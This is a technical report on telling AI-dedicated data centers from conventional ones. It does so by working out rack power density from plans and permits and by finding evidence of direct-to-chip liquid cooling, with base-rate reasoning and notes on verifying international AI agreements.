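# Rack power density and liquid cooling as signs of an AI data center

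## Racks, heat and what counts as an AI data center

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers them, cools them and connects them to a network. Most data centers run ordinary servers for websites, banks, governments and cloud services. In recent years companies have also built data centers to train and run AI models. These hold large numbers of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The two kinds of data center can look much alike from the road or in satellite images, and owners often don't disclose what they have installed. Outsiders can more easily find evidence about power and cooling, such as a floor plan, a permit for backup generators or a satellite image of rooftop machinery. This evidence can help show whether a data center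 is used for AI, because racks of recent accelerators draw far more power than racks of ordinary servers and are hard to cool with air.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

The computers in a data center sit in racks, upright steel frames that the International Energy Agency (IEA) compares to large refrigerators in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). Rows of racks fill a room called a data hall, where they share power and cooling, and one building may hold several halls. The developer Khazna, for example, announced a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

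Rack power density is the electrical power that the equipment in one rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives 10 kW as a common figure outside AI and more than 100 kW for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. A hall with five megawatts for its racks can power 500 of them at 10 kW each, or about 40 at 120 kW.

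IT power is the power available to servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility capacity, a ratio of 1.3. This is a peak PUE, since it compares capacities. Operators usually publish the ratio of energy used over a year, which tends to be slightly lower because the hottest days need the most cooling. The figure in a press release about a "100 MW data center" may be either facility power or IT power. At a PUE of 1.3, 100 MW of facility power leaves 77 MW for IT equipment.

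PUE is poor evidence that a data center runs AI. Google's data centers run search and video as well as AI, and they averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* quotes IEA figures for data centers in general, in which servers use about 60% of the electricity and storage and networking use about 5% each. Those shares imply a PUE of roughly 1.4.

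Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so 5 MW of IT power produces about 5 MW of heat that must be removed. In an air-cooled hall, fans in the servers pull cool air in at the front of the rack and blow warm air out at the back. Air conditioners then take up the heat and move it outdoors. Direct-to-chip liquid cooling replaces the airflow through the rack with liquid, which flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack. The liquid passes through a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which transfers heat from the racks' loop to the building's water while keeping the two separate, according to ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society. Outdoors, the heat can be released through an air-cooled chiller (a refrigeration machine with fans), a cooling tower that evaporates water, or a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans and no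 refrigeration).

### Why air runs short

One equation describes each stage of that journey:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

When heat is in kilowatts, mass flow is in kilograms of fluid per second. Specific heat is the energy, in kilojoules (kJ), needed to warm one kilogram of the fluid by one kelvin (K), which is the same size as one degree Celsius. The temperature rise is the difference between the fluid's temperature when it leaves and when it arrives.

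A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg and has a specific heat of about 1 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. If the air warms by 12 K passing through the rack, each cubic metre carries off 1.2 × 12 = 14.4 kJ. A 10 kW rack therefore needs 10 ÷ 14.4, or about 0.7 cubic metres of air a second, which is a gentle draught through a rack front about 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres tall. A 120 kW rack needs 8.3 cubic metres a second at the same temperature rise. That air would have to cross the same opening at about 25 km/h, and hardware blocks most of the opening.

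Water has a specific heat of 4.18 kJ per kilogram per kelvin, and a litre weighs a kilogram. With a 10 K rise, each litre removes 41.8 kJ, so the 120 kW rack needs 2.9 litres a second. A pipe 5 cm across can carry that comfortably. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise.

The best halls with raised floors supply 1,900 cubic feet of air a minute (0.9 cubic metres a second) through each perforated floor tile, according to *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021), a white paper from ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling. If the air warms by 12 K, that flow can remove about 13 kW of heat, so the 120 kW rack would need the air from more than nine tiles.

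Doubling the air's temperature rise through a server halves the airflow needed, but the power supplies and optical connectors at the back limit how hot the air can get. ASHRAE notes that fans often speed up to protect those parts rather than the main chips. Fans use 10% to 20% of the power in some of the denser air-cooled servers, compared with under 2% in many earlier ones, so a 50 kW rack may use 5 kW or more to move air.

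Air cooling has no hard limit on rack power density. Coolers placed above the racks, between them or in their rear doors shorten the distance hot air has to travel, and operators can leave part of each rack empty to reduce the heat it produces. Air can easily cool a 10 kW rack and, for practical purposes, cannot cool a 120 kW one, but a designer could choose either air or liquid cooling across a wide range in between.

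The same equation limits the evidence in two ways. First, it holds for any chip, whatever the chip computes, so liquid cooling is direct evidence of a dense rack but only indirect evidence of AI. Second, a hall's total heat does not depend on how tightly the owner packs it. Five megawatts from 500 ordinary racks and 5 MW from 40 accelerator racks need roughly the same outdoor cooling capacity, so a count of rooftop fans mainly indicates the hall's total power.

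### What "AI-dedicated" means

Here, a hall counts as AI-dedicated if most of its power goes to accelerators and the equipment that serves them. The definition includes that equipment because even a hall that runs only AI uses a lot of power on things other than accelerators. For many installations, Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying the power of the accelerator chips by 1.74, to allow for processors, memory, networking and storage. By that estimate, the chips use only 57% of the IT power in an AI-only hall, so the hall would barely qualify if only the chips counted.

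Epoch AI's database defines an AI data center more broadly, as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The definition doesn't require a minimum share of the hardware to be specialized for AI. This matters little for the database, which estimates only the AI chips at each site, but it makes the definition too loose for deciding whether a particular hall counts as an AI data center.

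Suppose a hall holds 184 ordinary racks at 10 kW and 16 accelerator racks at 120 kW. The site qualifies as an AI data center under Epoch AI's definition, and would qualify with a single accelerator rack. The hall looks conventional by rack count, since 92% of its racks hold ordinary servers, but the accelerator racks draw 1,920 of its 3,760 kW, or 51%. That makes it AI-dedicated by power, although removing one accelerator rack would bring the share below half. An analyst who assigned all 3,760 kW to accelerators would nearly double the hall's true AI capacity, while one who classified it as conventional would miss 1,152 GPUs, at 72 to a rack. For a hall like this, an estimate of the accelerators' share of power is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

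Other published figures use different units. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the entry rules for a separate dataset, counts clusters of accelerators on one continuous campus. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* divides electricity use by type of server, and projects that it will grow 30% a year to 2030 for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional ones. The mixed hall would count as at most one cluster in the first, and its electricity use would be split between the two server types in the second, so totals from different sources aren't directly comparable.

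An AI-dedicated hall can be easy to recognize even when its user is undisclosed. In Epoch AI's records, the chips may belong to someone other than the facility's owner or operator, and the AI company that uses them may be a third party.

### Is it a data center, and is it for AI?

Epoch AI lists three features that together distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists says a large building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse.

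Cooling equipment, backup power and a grid connection are good evidence that a building is a data center, but much weaker evidence that it is for AI, because a large conventional data center needs them too. The Federation's example images of chillers include Equinix's LD5 in Slough, which rents space to many customers, alongside a Microsoft site in Fayetteville, Georgia. Satellite images can't show the racks or GPUs once the roof is on, although images taken during construction may show how the rows will run.

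Answering the second question requires markers, which are observable features more common in AI-dedicated halls than in conventional ones. Examples include a rack schedule showing 120 kW positions and pipework running to every rack. A marker's value depends on how much more common it is in AI-dedicated halls and on what else might produce it.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

Mistaking a conventional hall for an AI hall is a false positive, and the reverse is a false negative. A liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting could easily cause a false positive. Amazon's standard data center has caused problems with false negatives. Epoch AI reports that the design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

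How far to trust a marker depends on both its error rates and the base rate, meaning the share of AI halls among the halls examined. Suppose a marker appears in 90% of AI halls and 10% of conventional ones, and an analyst checks 1,200 halls. If a third of them are AI halls, the marker appears in 360 AI halls and 80 conventional ones, so a hall with the marker has an 82% chance of being an AI hall. If only one in twenty is an AI hall, the marker appears in 54 AI halls and 114 conventional ones, and the chance falls to 32%.

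Both base rates are realistic, depending on whether one counts electricity or sites. The IEA puts data center electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and expects the AI-focused part to triple by 2030. The trade outlet Enlit World gives the 2030 figure as 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the total. AI data centers must be a far smaller share of sites, because they are so large. The 96 in Epoch AI's data average 157 MW of IT power, whereas a conventional data center may be around 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

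*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites it covers held about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026. Even if the remainder were spread over ten times as many sites, AI sites would make up at most about a tenth of all data centers. A data center picked at random therefore probably doesn't serve AI, although a megawatt picked at random has a fair chance of doing so. The sensible base rate is the one for similar buildings, which is high for a 200 MW campus begun in 2025 and low for a 5 MW hall on a business park.

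Base rates also matter for the first question. Koopmanschap and Barten use US survey data showing that 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers on a very large building are therefore unremarkable, but an array of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual enough to deserve a closer look. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have chillers.

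### Who needs the answer

Analysts who estimate AI capacity have the most direct need to know whether a data center houses AI hardware. Epoch AI often estimates IT power from the size and number of cooling units, then converts that power to a number of chips and the chips to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. The conversion from power to chips assumes that the power feeds accelerators, so applying it to a conventional hall gives a count of AI chips that aren't there.

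The other main users would be inspectors under an international agreement to limit AI development. No such agreement is in force, but several proposals describe how one might work. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat unauthorized data centers as one of two violations to detect. They would look from above for cooling units and heat, monitor electricity use, and send inspectors to match chip identifiers against declared inventories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, in which unusually high power use leads to an in-person inspection.

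In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten analyze, most existing chips come under control because their owners declare them, and the rest have to be found. They report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them, and they think further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. At their rough figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a million H100s would need about 1 GW. Hardware on that scale needs buildings, so it is possible to check both that declared chips have the racks, power and cooling to match and that halls full of accelerator racks have been declared.

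Some researchers would depend less on finding buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips through their narrow supply chain, because secret data centers may be hard to find and training could be spread across many small sites that together do the work of a large one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely on security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people with inside knowledge, and use satellite images as a supplement.

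That is a strong case against relying on markers alone, but they can still help decide which buildings to visit. An inspectorate could tolerate more false positives than a capacity analyst can, since a wasted visit does less harm than missing an undeclared hall. That tolerance has limits, though. If one hall in twenty were an AI hall, inspectors using the imaginary marker above would find ordinary servers on two visits out of three.

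## Working out rack power density from plans and permits

Rack power density is the most useful marker in planning documents, because anyone with a floor plan and a power figure can calculate it:

average rack power density = IT power ÷ rack positions

A rack position is a space on the plan for one rack, whether or not the rack is installed yet. If a hall has 24 MW of IT power and 180 positions, each position has 24,000 kW ÷ 180 = 133 kW. Few racks outside AI halls and supercomputers need that much. If the same hall had 2,400 positions, each would have 10 kW, which is about the level of an ordinary server rack.

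The power figure doesn't have to be exact. If the 24 MW is facility power, a PUE of 1.3 would leave 18.5 MW for IT, and the two densities would fall to 103 kW and 7.7 kW, which are still far apart. Counting spare equipment as capacity, or misjudging what the rack positions are for, can cause larger errors.

### Spare equipment and supporting racks

Operators install spare power equipment so that racks keep running when something fails. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to the DGX GB200 system, a rack of 72 GPUs draws about 120 kW. Its eight power shelves can supply 33 kW each, or 264 kW in total, which is more than twice what the rack draws because half of the shelves are spares.

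The supply circuits can mislead in the same way. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for the older DGX H100 server call for three circuits to each rack, any two of which can carry the whole load. Four of these servers draw at most 41 kW, but three 60-amp circuits at 415 volts have a combined capacity of 98 kW. An analyst who added up the circuit capacities would mistake this air-cooled rack for one of about 100 kW. The load in the rack schedule, which lists the equipment and power at each position, is the better figure to use. Supply ratings give only an upper limit, even with the spare circuits excluded.

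Counts of rack positions also need care, because an AI hall has racks for storage, networking and management too. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a reference design from a maker of power and cooling equipment, has 108 positions for a GB200 installation. Of these, 48 hold accelerator racks at 130 kW, 48 hold supporting racks at 14 kW, and 12 hold only cabling. The total is 6.9 MW, so the average over all positions is 64 kW, about half the density of an accelerator rack.

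At that average, a 24 MW GB200 hall would have about 375 positions. The hall with 180 positions must therefore differ from Vertiv's layout. Its racks may be denser than GB200 racks, its supporting equipment may be in another room, or the plan may show only the accelerator racks. All three explanations fit an AI hall, but they imply different numbers of chips.

### Working from floor area

Some planning documents give the size of a hall without showing the racks. In that case the analyst has to assume how much floor each rack needs:

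rack power density ≈ (IT power ÷ hall floor area) × floor area per rack

A rack 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep covers 0.72 square metres. A reasonable allowance is 2.5 to 3 square metres per rack, including its share of the aisles and the space around the rows. At 2.75 square metres per rack, a hall of 10 kW racks has about 3.6 kW per square metre, and a hall of 133 kW racks has about 48 kW. These figures are rough because designers vary aisle widths and sometimes put cooling equipment in the hall.

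The floor area used has to be that of the data hall. Planning applications often give the area of the whole building, which includes electrical rooms, cooling plant and offices. The electrical rooms and cooling plant depend mostly on total power, so they shrink much less than the hall when the racks get denser. Suppose a 24 MW building has 6,000 square metres of space outside the hall, whichever racks it uses. The 2,400 ordinary racks would need another 6,600 square metres, and the 180 dense ones about 500. Power per square metre of the whole building would be 1.9 kW with the ordinary racks and 3.7 kW with the dense ones. Rack density differs thirteenfold, but this figure differs only about twofold, which ordinary variation between buildings could easily produce.

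### Design, installed and measured density

A plan shows design density, which is the power that the hall can supply and cool at each rack position. Installed density is the rated power of the equipment actually there, and measured density is the power that the meters record. Installed density is often lower than design density because operators fill halls gradually and leave room for later hardware, and measured density is usually lower still.

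Nvidia gives its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a thermal design power of 227 kW. The company defines this as a level for planning power and cooling, "not a prediction of observed workload power". Racks in the same hall rarely all need their maximum power at once, so Nvidia offers MaxLPS, which uses software to move unused power between racks and more efficient cooling to free some of the site's power for computing. Nvidia says this lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same site power.

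Under MaxLPS, dividing a hall's IT power by its number of rack positions understates the power each rack is designed for. Each rack's wiring and cooling must still handle the full 227 kW, although the site can't supply that much to every rack at once. A hall with 22.7 MW of IT power could supply 100 racks at full power. If it had 140 positions, the division would give 162 kW per rack, 29% less than the design power. Nvidia also recommends building the space, power and cooling for all the planned racks from the start, then installing only as many as the first workload requires, so such a hall may have many empty positions when it opens.

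Design density is the best guide to what an owner built a hall for. A high meter reading is further evidence that dense racks are installed and running, but a low one may only mean that the hall is half empty or the chips are idle.

Average density is total power divided by the number of racks, modal density is the most common value, and peak density is that of the densest rack. These can differ widely. In the earlier example of a hall with 184 ordinary racks and 16 accelerator racks, the modal density is 10 kW, the average is 18.8 kW and the peak is 120 kW. A reader who saw only the modal or average figure couldn't tell that the 16 accelerator racks draw half the power.

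### Rack power by generation

Nvidia's H100 servers fit into ordinary racks and use air cooling. Nvidia advises against putting more than four in a rack because of the heat, so H100 racks rarely exceed about 41 kW. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the newer DGX B300 also puts four servers in a standard rack, which then draws about 56 kW. Nvidia says each server's fans move 1,500 cubic feet of air a minute at 70% speed. Four servers therefore move 2.8 cubic metres a second, which can carry away 56 kW if the air warms by about 16 K. Three of the best floor tiles in ASHRAE's white paper can supply that much air. Nvidia warns that some data centers will have to put fewer servers in each rack, and a rack with two would draw only 28 kW.

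Rack power rose sharply when Nvidia began to connect 72 GPUs within one rack. Copper cables at the back link the GPUs, so the chips have to sit close together. The first such rack, the GB200 NVL72, draws about 120 kW. Lenovo lists its GB300 version at a design power of 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. The Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs but has a design power of 227 kW, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling equipment for that figure.

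Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that its Vera Rubin rack had shipped. The rack brought in $20 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Older products remain in use, and Lenovo was still adding parts to its GB300 range in May 2026. A hall that opens at the end of 2026 could plausibly have racks from 56 kW to 227 kW.

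The power draw of the next generation, Rubin Ultra, is uncertain. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that its Kyber rack would draw 600 kW and arrive in the second half of 2027 (Data Center Dynamics, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). A year later the company showed a different design. Lockwood, who writes about high-performance computing, found that it had about half the GPU density of the first. Nvidia did not give a new power figure, and Lockwood thinks it is unclear whether the rack now draws 300 kW. He also expects a separate cabinet of power equipment beside every Kyber rack. A plan might then show two positions for each accelerator rack, which would halve the average power density.

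The date is in dispute too. heise online's *Kyber Rack*, written after the 2026 presentation, still gave the second half of 2027. In July 2026 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that problems with a large circuit board inside the rack had delayed it to 2028, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia denied the delay, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, and said in November that its roadmap was on track. Either way, a hall that opens in 2026 will not have these racks at first, although its owner may have reserved power for them.

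| Rack | GPUs | Rack power | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four DGX H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW at peak | Older generation | Nvidia |
| Four DGX B300 servers | 32 | About 56 kW | Available | Nvidia |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | About 120 kW | Installed from 2024 on | Nvidia |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW design, 155 kW peak | Available | Lenovo |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 kW design | Shipping | Nvidia |
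| Rubin Ultra (Kyber) | 144 | 600 kW in the first design, unclear since | Announced | Lockwood |

These figures don't carry over to racks of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, because a rack's power depends on how many chips it holds as well as on the chip. An analyst who knows both can roughly estimate the rack's power by multiplying the total power of its chips by 1.74, a multiplier from Epoch AI. A rack of 64 hypothetical 500-watt chips would draw about 56 kW. A rack with 16 of them would draw about 14 kW and look like a slightly dense server rack. The method overestimates the rack's power if the storage and network equipment is in other racks.

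Total power can also give a rough count of accelerator racks. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the GB200 allows 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks and their supporting equipment, or 150 kW per accelerator rack. A 24 MW hall could therefore hold 160 GB200 racks, with 11,520 GPUs. Dividing by 120 kW would give 200 racks, a quarter too many.

### What ordinary data centers run

Whether a rack power density is unusual depends on the densities at other data centers. The best evidence on these comes from Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers and has surveyed their operators every year since 2011. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) collected answers online in the spring from 801 owners and operators, just over half of them in North America and Europe. Respondents could skip questions, so individual results have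 smaller samples.

In the survey, 679 respondents gave the most common rack density in their data center. The average passed 11 kW for the first time, up from 9 kW in 2025. A few very dense sites account for most of the increase. About 6% of facilities have typical racks of 30 kW or more, and without them the average is 7.8 kW, compared with 7.5 kW a year earlier. The most common band is still 4–5 kW, with 28% of facilities, and 69% are below 10 kW.

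Facilities are more likely to have a few dense racks than to be dense throughout. Among the 676 respondents who gave their highest density, 24% had racks of 30 kW or more, up from 19% in 2025, and 13% had racks above 50 kW.

These percentages count every facility equally, whatever its size. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which summarizes the same survey, reports that 40% of facilities have less than 3 MW of IT capacity and 24% have 30 MW or more. Suppose that 99 sites have 5 MW each and one campus full of accelerators has 500 MW. A survey of all 100 would find dense racks at 1% of facilities, although that campus has just over half of the capacity. The percentages can also overstate the share of capacity in dense racks, since a single 60 kW rack is enough to put a large conventional data center among the 13%.

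The sample is also a problem because only 6% of respondents described their organization as a cloud, hosting or online software provider, a group that includes the owners of many of the largest AI data centers. More than half ran data centers for their own company's use. Although the survey is good evidence of what an ordinary data center looks like, it is a poor guide to how much of the world's capacity serves AI.

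Schneider Electric's *Data center power density* gives a much higher average of 27 kW for 2026. The company sells power and cooling equipment and doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. Counting racks or megawatts instead of facilities could explain some of the difference, because large, dense sites would then count for more.

### Choosing a threshold

Survey respondents also identified the applications behind each facility's densest racks, and could choose more than one. Of the 648 who answered, 59% chose enterprise software such as databases, 27% high-performance computing, 21% training generative AI models, and 21% running them. The totals understate AI's role in very dense racks, because the question covered the densest racks at each site, and at three-quarters of sites those are below 30 kW. Donnellan and colleagues report that enterprise software and similar applications lead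 below 50 kW, while high-performance computing and AI training lead above it.

A threshold of 30 kW catches full racks of H100 servers and everything newer in the table. It misses half-filled racks, such as those with two B300 servers. It also catches many racks with no accelerators, and this will probably get worse. According to Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026), ordinary two-processor servers will soon draw close to 2 kW under heavy workloads, so 16 of them would take a rack past 30 kW.

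A 50 kW threshold excludes most enterprise racks. Owners have little financial reason to pack ordinary servers that tightly, since Uptime Institute finds that the savings on space and wiring shrink above about 20–25 kW, where the power and cooling equipment costs more. A rack above 50 kW therefore probably contains hardware that has to be close together. However, the threshold also excludes H100 racks at 41 kW and three-server B300 racks at about 42 kW.

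A threshold of 100 kW excludes nearly all conventional racks except those in supercomputers. It includes the GB200 and its successors but misses every H100 and B300 rack in the table. It also fails if the analyst applies it to a hall's average, because a hall built entirely for GB200 racks averages only 64 kW in Vertiv's layout.

The best general threshold is 50 kW per rack position. An analyst with a rack schedule can add up the power of all positions above 50 kW and check whether the total exceeds half of the hall's IT power, in line with the definition of an AI-dedicated hall. In Vertiv's layout, those positions account for 90% of the power. Positions between 30 and 50 kW need supporting evidence, such as an order for accelerators or a construction date in 2023 or 2024, when the H100 was the leading chip.

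If only the hall's average is available, 30 kW is a better threshold, because supporting racks pull the average down. A hall with one 14 kW supporting rack for every 56 kW B300 rack would average 35 kW. Few conventional halls are likely to average 30 kW or more, because only about 6% of the facilities in Uptime's survey have typical racks that dense, and some of those are AI sites.

No density threshold will separate AI halls from supercomputers that use ordinary processors, because such supercomputers can be just as dense. A scientific computer built mainly from GPUs counts as AI-dedicated here, even if its owner uses it to model the climate, because most of its power goes to accelerators.

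## Establishing whether the racks are liquid cooled

A trustworthy rack schedule that shows racks of 120 kW can be enough to establish that they are liquid cooled. Often there is no schedule, or it shows racks of 30 to 60 kW, which could be cooled by air or liquid. An analyst then has to look for the cooling equipment, in documents or on site.

### From the chip to the building's water

In direct-to-chip cooling, cold plates sit on the chips. They are flat metal blocks, usually copper, with narrow channels inside. Coolant enters each plate through one hose and leaves, warmer, through another. According to *AI turns to liquid cooling as sector heating up* (Ma, 2026), a cold plate no bigger than a palm now has to remove 2,000 to 3,000 watts of heat. If the coolant is water and warms by 10 K, this takes three to four litres a minute.

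The hoses lead to a manifold, a pair of vertical pipes at the back of the rack. One pipe supplies coolant to the servers and the other collects it. Servers connect to the manifold through quick disconnects, couplings that seal when disconnected, so a technician can remove a server without draining the rack. Technicians connect some couplings by hand. Blind-mate couplings engage by themselves as the server slides into the rack, which suits dense racks and maintenance by robots, according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线's *液冷行业：国内液冷服务器渗透率突破20%* (2026).

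Pipes connect the manifold to the CDU, which may be inside the rack or outside it, serving several racks, as UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Innovative data centre cooling technologies in China* (2021) explains. Inside the CDU, pumps circulate coolant through the racks' loop, and thin metal plates separate that coolant from the building's water. The separation protects the cold plates, whose channels clog easily, and limits how much liquid a leak near the servers can release. Engineers often label the racks' loop TCS, for technology cooling system, and the building's loop FWS, for facility water system.

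Chips overheat quickly if the pumps stop. A tenth of a litre of still water under a 2 kW chip would warm by nearly 5 K a second. According to the Uptime Institute report *AI and cooling* (Rahkonen, 2025), halls therefore tend to have spare CDUs, and operators typically run the CDUs from the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that bridge a power cut. As a result, CDUs should appear in the electrical drawings as well as the mechanical ones.

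### Other ways to cool a dense rack

Most data centers cool their servers with room air. Air handlers around the edge of the hall blow cold air towards the racks, and barriers often separate it from the warm exhaust. For denser racks, designers can put air coolers between them or fit a rear-door heat exchanger, a radiator 10 to 30 cm deep that replaces the rack's back door. In both cases water comes close to the servers, but air still cools the chips.

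Immersion cooling uses a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity instead of cold plates. Technicians lower whole servers into the tank, which passes their heat to the building's water. A large tank typically measures 3 by 1.5 by 1.5 metres, according to Rahkonen.

| Method | Typical power per rack | What it needs from the building |
|---|---|---|
| Room air | Up to 20–25 kW, or 10–15 kW in older halls | Air handlers and a clear path for air |
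| Coolers between racks | Up to 50 kW | Usually water pipes to each cooler |
| Rear-door heat exchangers | Up to 50 kW | Water pipes to each rack and space behind it |
| Liquid-to-air units beside the rack | 40–70 kW | A rack position for each unit and enough room air cooling for all the heat |
| Direct-to-chip with building water | Above 50 kW | CDUs, pipes to each rack and usually some air cooling |
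| Immersion | Above 150 kW per tank | Water for the tanks, floor space and lifting gear |

Rahkonen offers the power ranges as guidelines. Nvidia's air-cooled B300 rack, at about 56 kW, exceeds the figure for rear doors. Read and Schulz (2023) point out in *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* that direct-to-chip equipment fits standard cabinets. The outline of a rack on a floor plan therefore won't show whether it uses direct-to-chip or air cooling.

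Liquid-to-air units, or sidecars, are the easiest type of liquid cooling to miss. A sidecar is a cabinet containing pumps, a radiator and fans that sits next to the accelerator rack. Coolant circulates between the two, and the fans blow the heat into the hall as warm air. The chips have cold plates, but no facility water pipe runs to the rack, and the mechanical drawings may show an ordinary air-cooled hall.

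The room's air handlers still have to remove all the heat from racks with sidecars. If they can remove 5 MW, the hall can support at most 71 such racks at 70 kW each, and fewer if it has other equipment. Sidecars also lower the hall's average density, because each accelerator rack and its sidecar take up two positions. The average is 35 kW per position for a 70 kW rack and 20 kW for a 40 kW rack. A hall containing only 40 kW accelerator racks and their sidecars would therefore fall below the 30 kW threshold for averages.

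### The liquid share

Even direct-to-chip cooling often leaves some of the heat to air. Cold plates cover the hottest chips, while memory, drives and power supplies may still rely on fans. The liquid share is the fraction of a rack's heat that leaves in the liquid:

liquid share = heat carried off by liquid ÷ rack power

Rahkonen says that air typically removes 5% to 30% of the heat, and sometimes as much as 50%. Equipment maker Vertiv (2024) gives a similar range for its own cold-plate products, in which liquid removes about 50% to 95% of the heat.

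Direct-to-chip cooling can leave a lot of heat for air to remove. Rahkonen gives the example of a 130 kW Nvidia rack in which liquid removes 70% of the heat, leaving 39 kW for air. That is more than room air can usually handle, so he concludes that the rack would also need a rear-door heat exchanger. A hall with rear-door heat exchangers or large air handlers may therefore still use direct-to-chip cooling.

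Designers can raise the share of heat removed by liquid above 90% by adding cold plates to memory and storage. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that the company went further with Rubin, which has no fans and uses liquid to cool every chip and networking component. Parker calls this the first fully liquid-cooled AI infrastructure. Rahkonen had already listed a supercomputer system, HPE's Cray Olympus, whose cold plates can absorb all the heat, so a rack without fans is not necessarily a Rubin rack.

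An analyst who knows the liquid share can estimate how much of a hall's power goes to liquid-cooled racks:

share of IT power in liquid-cooled racks = (heat carried by liquid ÷ hall's IT power) ÷ liquid share

In Vertiv's GB200 reference design, accelerator racks draw 90% of the hall's 6.9 MW. If liquid carried 70% of the racks' heat, it would carry 4.4 MW, or 63% of the hall's total. Dividing 63% by 0.7 gives the correct 90%. An analyst who skipped this last step would conclude that over a third of the hall's power went to ordinary equipment.

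By the same reasoning, if liquid carries 70% of the heat from every accelerator rack, a hall can be AI-dedicated once liquid carries 35% of the hall's heat. With Rubin racks, the cutoff would be 50%.

### Evidence in drawings and purchase records

The equipment schedule is the best place to start, because it usually lists the number and capacity of both the CDUs and the air handlers. Counting spare units can inflate the result. If the Vertiv hall had four 1.5 MW CDUs, one of them a spare, counting all four would give 6 MW. At a liquid share of 70%, the formula would put 124% of the hall's power in liquid-cooled racks. A figure above 100% means that the total includes spares or that the assumed liquid share is too low.

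Piping drawings show where the water goes. In a hall with room air cooling, the pipes end at the air handlers. Pipes to every rack could serve either cold plates or rear doors, and Rahkonen notes that some rear doors also have CDUs, so the presence of a CDU doesn't settle which. The connections at the rack can distinguish the two, since a rear door needs one supply and one return connection, whereas cold plates need a manifold with two couplings for each server. Vertiv's product range includes stainless steel pipes for the racks' loop, so a change of pipe material at the CDU is a further clue.

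A pipe's diameter sets a rough upper limit on how much heat its water can carry away. Water moving at 2 metres a second through a pipe 20 cm across, and warming by 10 K, carries about 2.6 MW of heat. If that pipe feeds a row of 16 racks, it could remove about 160 kW from each. Engineers often choose larger pipes than they need, so the racks may produce much less heat than this.

Cold plates usually arrive inside the servers, but buyers may order the manifolds, hoses, couplings and coolant separately. The number of couplings can help estimate the number of racks. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 18 computing trays and 9 switch trays, so its manifold needs at least 54 couplings, two for each tray. An order for 2,600 would be enough for 48 racks.

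Coolant is weaker evidence. Parker describes Rubin's coolant as 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a mixture that suppliers sell as PG25. DCD's *Castrol ON PG25 cooling fluids validated for NVIDIA AI factory* reports that one brand has passed a review for use with Nvidia's systems. An order for PG25 suggests cold plates, but the same fluid can also cool ordinary processors. Parker also says operators fill the loop once for the life of the facility, so there may be one large order shortly before opening and little afterwards.

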